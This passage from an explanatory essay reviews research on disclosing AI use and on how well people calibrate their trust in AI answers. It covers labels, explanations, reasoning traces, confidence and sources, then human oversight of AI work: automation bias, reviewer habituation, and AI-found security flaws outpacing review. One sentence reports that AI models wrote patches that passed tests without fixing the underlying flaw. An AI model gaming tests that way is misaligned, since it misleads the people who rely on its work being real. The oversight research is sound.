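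*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that authors are most tempted to underreport AI use in their most important work, because they have the most to lose by disclosing it there. This holds only if importance raises the loss from disclosure proportionally more than the loss from being caught. If both losses double, underreporting still benefits the author only when the chance of being caught is below one half.

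Hiding AI use may also prolong distrust of AI users, if people distrust them partly because AI use seems unusual. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of computing students, concludes that shame affects whether students hide their AI use more than whether they use AI. Students who hide it can leave their classmates with a false idea of how common it is.

### Changing the costs

These penalties can change. If a workplace began to treat AI use as ordinary and the penalty for disclosing it fell from 1 unit to 0.2, hiding it would be better for a worker's reputation only if the chance of exposure was below 10%. If the penalty fell to zero, as Butler and colleagues' results suggest it might among some engineers, nobody would have a reputational reason to hide AI use.

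Mandatory rules can increase the loss from exposure. A sanction that raised it from 2 units to 4 would lower the threshold from one half to one quarter. Schilke and Reimann warn that without strong enforcement, people who comply will lose others' trust while those who don't will keep it.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this choice for people who publish on a platform such as YouTube. Suppose that a video made with AI is worth 1 to viewers if they don't know how it was made, and a fraction f of that if it has an AI label. The platform detects 60% of concealed AI use, and detection cuts the labelled value by a further fifth. Before any fine, the two options are worth

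disclosing: f

concealing: 0.6 × 0.8f + 0.4 × 1 = 0.48f + 0.4

Disclosing is better only when f is above about 0.77, so creators whose viewers mind AI most have the strongest reason to hide their use of it, unless they avoid AI altogether. A fine of 20% of the video's value lowers the threshold to about 0.54. But the platform may not want such a fine, because in the model it earns most with no penalty once AI content is valuable enough.

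The model also assumes that creators falsely accused of using AI can clear their names without any burden. Wu and colleagues note that, in practice, detectors are often less than 80% accurate. Suppose that half of 100 writers secretly use AI and that a detector is right 80% of the time for both groups. It will flag 40 of the 50 who used AI and 10 of the 50 who didn't, so one in five accusations will be false. Stricter enforcement would then reduce trust in some people who hadn't used AI.

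Announcing that AI use is acceptable may not be enough to change norms. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator would choose whom to invite back for better-paid work. The evaluator was told to consider only how accurate each worker was likely to be on the same AI-assisted task. When the evaluator could see how often workers changed their answers to match the AI, workers did so in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when this was private, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track records did not help.

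The workers' fears were realistic. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, and tied the raters' pay to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They lowered a worker's rating slightly more for following three more AI recommendations than for getting one more answer wrong.

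## Matching reliance to accuracy

Almog's freelancers were less accurate because they followed the AI less, but the same reluctance would have made them more accurate if the AI's advice had been worse. To judge whether someone relies on AI too much, we need to know how often the AI is right and whether the person can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Perfectly calibrated reliance would mean accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one, which nobody manages. Discernment is one measure of how close people come. It is the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. Someone who accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones has a discernment of 60 percentage points. Someone who accepts every answer has a discernment of zero, as does someone who decides by coin toss, on average.

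### Two measures that need a first answer

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system might have made the same mistake alone, or might have given up a correct diagnosis because of the advice. Discernment treats the two cases alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two measures from the rest:

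relative AI reliance = times a person who was wrong switched to correct advice / all times the person was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times a person who was right resisted wrong advice / all times the person was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a trainee accountant sorts expenses with the help of AI software. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the software's is right, and she switches in 28 of them (70%). In 10 cases she is right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7 of them (70%). Later she comes to trust the software more, and she switches in 36 of the 40 cases (90%) but keeps her answer in only 4 of the 10 (40%). Her employer would see an improvement, because she now gets 40 of these 50 cases right instead of 35, but she also gives up most of her right answers when the software contradicts them.

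The two measures can move in opposite directions in experiments too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations containing examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw explanations listing the important features of the case. But they were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals from about 1 percentage point to 25 or more.

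Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 10 reported relative AI reliance, 9 reported relative self-reliance, and 16 reported how often the final decision was correct. The participants were novices in 20 of the studies. Measuring relative reliance requires participants to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down an answer before asking a chatbot, and they often ask because they have no answer. Having to commit to an answer may also make participants think harder than they otherwise would.

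### Why more trust can leave discernment at zero

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user who can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones accepts 70% of each. The designers then add a show of effort, such as a list of steps that scrolls past before each answer. The display is unrelated to accuracy, but it raises the user's acceptance of both right and wrong answers to 85%.

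| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 0 |
| With the display | 68 (85%) | 17 (85%) | 0 |

Trust has risen, as a survey would probably show. But an accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as before, because 14 of the 70 accepted answers were wrong then and 17 of 85 are wrong now, which is 20% in both cases. The gradual appearance of text on compar:IA may raise trust in the same way, since visitors called the same wording incorrect less often when they had watched it appear.

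The display still helped the user. A decision is good if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Without the display, the user accepts 56 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, which makes 62 good decisions. With it, the user makes 68 + 3 = 71. More trust helped because the system is usually right. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, the same display would cut the good decisions from 38 to 29. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research often confuses reliance with the quality of decisions, and this example shows why they need separate measures.

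If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who accepts them all makes 80 good decisions, which is hard to improve on. Suppose a more careful user accepts 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, a discernment of 45 points. This user rejects 12 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and so also makes 80 good decisions. Rejecting answers improves the total only if more of the rejected answers are wrong than right.

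The calculation changes if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Accepting everything then causes 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm, whereas the careful user's decisions cause 12 + (8 × 5) = 52. Telling right answers from wrong ones matters much more for a pharmacist checking doses than for someone choosing a film.

### Whether AI labels make readers check better

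Platforms and lawmakers often hope that an AI label will prompt people to read more carefully. If it did, readers would believe false items less and true items about as much as before, so their discernment would improve.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true and half false. Some were the original human headlines, and others were written by ChatGPT from the same articles. An AI label lowered belief in the headlines and willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or ChatGPT had written them. Labelling false headlines "false" lowered the same ratings by 9.33 points.

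Without any label, readers rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale, but they were slightly more willing to share the false ones. An AI label that lowers accuracy ratings and willingness to share about equally for true and false headlines doesn't help readers tell them apart or choose better what to share.

The second experiment suggests why the label lowered belief in true headlines. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". Those told it meant that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft were no more sceptical of labelled headlines than of unlabelled ones. Those told it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article were more sceptical, and so were those who got no definition. Without a definition, readers apparently assume that AI did all the work. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false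 content as false, even when AI made it.

An experiment on science posts in China found a worse result. The researchers took rumours and their corrections from an official fact-checking site and had GPT-4 rewrite them in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts, four accurate and four false, on a five-point scale. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI", which was true of all eight.

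The label lowered ratings of the true posts by about 0.2 points. The reported coefficients imply that it raised ratings of the false ones by about 0.7, so the gap in ratings between true and false posts narrowed by about 0.9 points. People with a low opinion of AI did not judge the posts any better. They marked down the labelled true posts more than others did, and the label still raised their ratings of false posts, although by less on one of the two topics.

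The researchers suggest that readers see a machine as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, and also as cold, which hurts a good explanation, but they did not measure either belief. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgment and so moved every rating towards the middle of the scale. The true posts were chosen for pretest ratings above 3.5 and the false posts for ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, so ratings of both had room to move that way. Eight posts about food and disease are too few to show that labels generally help false claims. Chinese attitudes to AI, the wording of the notice or the longer texts could each explain why the result differs from Altay and Gilardi's. The label did not improve discernment in either study.

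### Labels and persuasion

A reader can be persuaded by a message without rating it highly, so Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured changes of opinion directly. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Everyone then read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of the policy and gave their opinion again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

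Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The labels also didn't reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so these results weren't due to people ignoring the label.

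The label had a good chance of affecting readers in this study, because the researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views. But it described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the distrust a plain label would cause. The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment can't show whether a label would help people resist a false argument. A label lowered belief in headlines but not in these messages, perhaps because readers of a headline have almost nothing else to judge by, while readers of a full argument can judge its reasons.

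An AI label is evidence about accuracy only where AI content and other content are false at different rates. Even then, a careful AI summary and an AI-generated claim about a made-up cure carry the same label, so it can't help a reader decide which to trust.

### Longer explanations

Showing the machine's work could help more than a label, because an explanation gives the reader something to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use explanations this way. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest stated only how sure the model was.

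People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the statement. But the extra text did not help them recognise right answers. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the statement, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance could easily produce the difference between 54% and 57%.

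A longer explanation looks like more work, so this result fits the effort heuristic. But Steyvers and colleagues did not ask about effort, and people may have been more confident simply because they had read more reasons. Either way, lengthening the explanations would have raised people's confidence without making it more accurate.

### Displays of reasoning

Some models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and many chatbots show users the trace or a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these displays lead people to accept wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but could rarely solve the problems, and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance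 exam. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether the AI's answer was right.

Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of support. The last column of the table is the first column minus the second.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
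| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for traces. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so discernment was as high as with the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation is better where a wrong answer would do serious harm, because people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, and even the gap in discernment between the trace and no support could be due to chance.

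The ratings of helpfulness are more worrying. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a separate model wrote that argument after the answer existed, so the argument could not have shown how the first model got there. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. People may stop looking for mistakes when a trace reads smoothly, and a muddled trace may be a useful warning.

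People also seem to read reasoning less critically when they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on reasoning chains that contained different kinds of error. Those who agreed with the model's answer trusted it more and noticed fewer of the errors. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree.

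Explanations can improve people's decisions without helping them tell right advice from wrong, as in the worked example. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the advice more often by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

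This agrees with the review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which concludes that explanations rarely help people rely on AI appropriately. Whether an explanation helps depends on whether it lets someone verify the answer. For example, people can easily check a route drawn on a map against the roads. But if a program lists the words that led it to call a hotel review fake, the reader still has to guess whether those words are signs of a fake.

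### Stated confidence

A cue helps people match their reliance to accuracy if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. A model's confidence could be such a cue. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt.

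Models have some useful information about their own errors. Steyvers and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers. In the random-pair test, this internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. So the explanations left out much of the information about accuracy that the probabilities contained.

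Steyvers and colleagues then examined the effect of matching the wording to the models' internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones. They selected the responses from people who had happened to see matching wording, rather than running a new experiment. In those responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

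However, their final answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better way to find the right one, such as a reference book or a colleague, and these participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores also calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. Raees and Papangelis likewise found in their review that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance.

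A chatbot's stated confidence is a weaker cue to accuracy than its internal probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models judge an answer less accurately when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. It recommends pasting the answer into a new request as if the user had written it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a related point in its title. A percentage from a chatbot is therefore of little use until someone has checked many such percentages against whether the answers were correct.

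### Track records

The simplest evidence of accuracy is how often a system has been right before. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could spot, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors are random, a track record is all the user needs, because the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the user on average, and never if it is less accurate.

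If a system makes more errors on some types of task than others, a track record broken down by type can give people discernment that an overall figure can't. Suppose that 50 of the 100 answers in the earlier example are dates and 50 are legal citations, and that the system gets 48 of the dates and 32 of the citations right. The overall record of 80% doesn't help a user choose which answers to doubt. With the breakdown, a user can accept every date and look up all 50 citations. Before any lookups, this user has accepted 48 of the 80 right answers (60%) and 2 of the 20 wrong ones (10%), a discernment of 50 points.

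Experiments support the use of track records less strongly than the arithmetic does. In Dietvorst's experiments, watching a good model perform gave people more realistic expectations of it but made them less willing to use it. Accurate figures may therefore correct people's beliefs without improving their choices. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance one decision at a time and seldom examine how it develops, so there is little evidence about what people learn from a record over months.

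Personal experience with AI is a poor substitute for measuring its performance. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people doing short tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. People expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and it slowed them down on the easier tasks. Using AI did not correct this overestimate. People who had to use it for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who started without it, and were more likely to think it was faster. The study measured time rather than accuracy, but lost time is easier to notice than an error that nobody points out.

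### Checkable sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared how explanations and links to sources affect reliance on AI answers. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with an answer from Theta, a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

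| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discernment was negative without sources because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. A good cue should do both, but people with sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

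Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were provided. Those who don't click may still take the links as a sign of care, much as Buell and Norton's participants did with the animated list of searches. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links, which favoured sources in the comparison. They cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support an answer.

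*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI answer about research papers to its evidence. People trusted the AI less with this interface but relied on it just as much. The researchers think checking took too much effort for the benefit people expected. People also got no feedback that could have taught them when their doubts were justified. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Using the evidence may have made people more cautious, or cautious people may have been more likely to use it.

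People can spot some errors without looking anything up. Kim and colleagues noticed that 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. This evidence comes from only three examples, all in short texts that anyone could follow. A system that wrote more consistently would remove this clue without necessarily being more accurate.

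## Human oversight of AI work

An overseer of AI work acts for other people, such as a hospital's patients or a program's users. The overseer decides which parts of the work to check, checks them, and then approves the work, corrects it or stops it. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer for their own use only has to decide whether to believe it.

Beliefs about effort and authorship can affect each of these steps. An editor with forty AI-assisted drafts and one free afternoon may start with the ones that look hurried. She may read a draft more generously if a colleague she respects has put his name on it. Correcting a draft takes more effort than approving it with one click. If she approves a draft that contains an invented quotation, she will probably be held responsible for it, even though she didn't write it.

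### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error) or to follow wrong advice (a commission error). Overreliance also has other causes. For example, someone who cannot check an answer may accept a wrong one without any bias.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

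*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

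Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert was right at first and then changed their mind, whereas the mammogram figures include cases that a radiologist would have misread anyway. The mammogram experiment had an unusually high error rate and did not test whether the same wrong suggestion from a colleague would have misled radiologists as much.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who could consult sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Both groups had AI, so the second group could have scored lower because it lost good advice as well as because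 it followed bad advice. In a study of 223 health professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. The clinical notes of doctors with the chatbot were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without one. The doctors with the chatbot may have used their own judgment or simply ignored it.

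### Whether reviewers look in the wrong place

Automation bias concerns what people do with an output once they have it in front of them. Signs of effort might also mislead them earlier, when they decide what to check:

1. Reviewers use signs of effort to decide where to look.
2. AI output carries those signs whether or not it is right.
3. So reviewers of AI work look in the wrong places.

The most direct evidence for the first premise comes from *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 people with code review experience about proposed changes written by AI. Respondents said they would give time to a change if it had a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who answered questions and would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting a change off was a generic AI-written description (64.9%).

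This supports the premise only in part. The findings are self-reported, and the reviewers were looking for signs that a person had checked the code, which are better evidence of quality than signs of long hours. They also gave more attention to work that looked careful and turned the rest away. The argument holds only if reviewers do the opposite, approving careful-looking work with little scrutiny and examining the rest. That may happen in a company or hospital where the overseer has to handle all the work, but the evidence for it comes from lay readers. In earlier experiments, people rated armour higher when they thought it had taken longer to make, and had more confidence in AI answers with longer explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent AI writing makes clinicians' automation bias worse.

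Journal reviewers seem likely to mistake polished prose for good research. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and that they should now mostly disregard the writing. But it is hard to tell from a journal's records whether polish influences its reviewers. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) points out that journals may reject heavily AI-written papers because the research is worse, whatever reviewers think of the prose.

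The second premise has direct evidence. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They found that AI use had reversed the usual link between complex writing and quality, so many linguistically complex papers had little substance. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found a similar problem in software. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they asked two AI models to repair six serious security flaws, and the models often wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

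Even if both premises are true, checking rough-looking work first is worse than checking at random only if polished work contains more errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 reports contain serious errors, that half of the reports look rough and half look polished, and that a reviewer has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would catch 2 of the errors on average. If 8 of the errors are in the rough half, checking 20 rough reports would catch about 3 (20 × 8/50 = 3.2). If errors are equally common in both halves, checking rough reports would also catch 2, so the reviewer loses a useful guide but does no worse than chance. If 8 of the errors are in the polished half, checking rough reports would catch fewer than one.

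Nobody appears to have tested the conclusion on working reviewers. A test would need to vary polish and correctness separately and record where the reviewers looked. Knowing that AI wrote something may also make people more careful. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that code by AI agents tends to get more discussion and somewhat longer reviews than code by people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies of how people review AI code contradict one another and that many use the same dataset.

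### The reviewer's own effort

Reviewers also have to decide how much effort to spend themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

Review may also become more superficial with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

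Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving AI code as their workload grew. But they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, approving more of it and commenting less would be reasonable.

Reviewers' workload grows because AI speeds up writing more than checking. Suppose a report takes eight hours to write and one hour to check, so one reviewer can keep up with eight writers. If AI cuts the writing time to ten minutes, one writer can produce 48 reports in an eight-hour day, and checking them takes six reviewers. Unless checking also gets faster, the organisation must hire more reviewers, check less of the work or produce fewer reports.

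### Finding flaws faster than people can check them

Project Glasswing and related work at Anthropic are a large-scale example of this. Anthropic's Claude models look for security flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic reports them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and the table shows its figures for 2 November 2026.

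| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports less favourable figures from the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. By these counts, maintainers have fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

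People are also the bottleneck before the reports go out. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) listed over 29,000 possible flaws in early October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the list had grown by roughly 9,000, while people had reviewed a few hundred more. Anthropic says limited capacity has also delayed reports of many flaws that it or its partners had already confirmed.

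In October Anthropic began offering projects a faster service that sends them unreviewed findings, leaving the maintainers to check them. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Stenberg's team had assessed 25 of the first 34 and found that 19 were not security flaws and 6 were minor ones. By contrast, the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, though that figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix. One project can't show how reliable the unreviewed reports are in general.

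An overseer with thousands of reports would naturally start with the most serious. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A model's ratings hardly help an overseer decide where to start when it rates nearly every flaw as severe.

VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which gives it an interest in the comparison. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 15 fixes added to the ledger since September as a sign of failure, but patches take time to write, so the count will always lag.

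Reports are easier to handle when they include a quick way to check them. In an earlier project, Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports, many of them based on inputs that made the program crash. The next version fixed most of the problems. A maintainer can run such an input and see the crash without considering how carefully anyone wrote the report. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project sends only findings that it has double-checked and can demonstrate. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

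### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first. Together these reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. The method also takes up much of the time AI was meant to save, and it doesn't always prevent overreliance. The pathology experts had judged every image alone beforehand, but wrong advice still changed some of their correct judgments.

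Another remedy is to plant errors in the AI's work, much as airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. This helps because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and its reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

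A manager can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a reviewer is missing. If the manager hides 20 errors in a batch of AI-written reports, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 30 real errors, the reviewer has caught 60% of the planted errors. The batch therefore probably contained about 50 real errors (30 / 0.6), and about 20 are still there. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Somebody also has to make the planted errors and remove every one before the reports go out.

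A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work independently, so the second should not see the first one's verdict. If each misses 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the same confident prose reassures them both, they could both miss close to 30%. Two independent reviews take about twice as much work as one.

Checking AI work according to its risk takes less staff time than checking all of it. A hospital might check every drug dose that an AI system writes and one in twenty of its appointment letters. To choose these rates, the hospital needs to know which kinds of work go wrong most often and do the most harm, and it can learn that only if it also checks a random sample of work that seems safe. Otherwise it could miss errors such as appointment letters that send patients to the wrong clinic.

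### AI systems as reviewers

Another AI system is often the cheapest second reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written code changes with any recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed 57.6% and people alone had reviewed 8.1%. People alone had reviewed 25.2% of changes written by people. Some people may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

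AI reviewers sometimes do work that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One expert remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code where the AI found a possible error in a paper's main data.

Who made a piece of work also affects how AI reviewers rate it. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed the same human-written news article to 1,970 people and two AI models. Both the people and the models rated it slightly lower when it carried a note that AI had assisted the writer. The models' penalties were 0.11 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. One model also favoured Black authors and the other favoured women, but these preferences largely disappeared when the note was present.

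*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models from 2024. Asked directly, the models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. When they saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm too often, even when the algorithm had been right half the time and the expert 90% of the time. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in people, who turned away from a good algorithm after watching it make mistakes.

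In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models. These were much better at betting on the more accurate predictor and leaned only slightly towards algorithms, and their trust ratings favoured algorithms more often than before. A company that uses a model as a reviewer therefore needs to repeat such tests whenever it changes models, for example by giving the reviewer identical work under different names.

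### Whether people and AI do better together

Organizations often add a human reviewer to AI work to combine the strengths of people and AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

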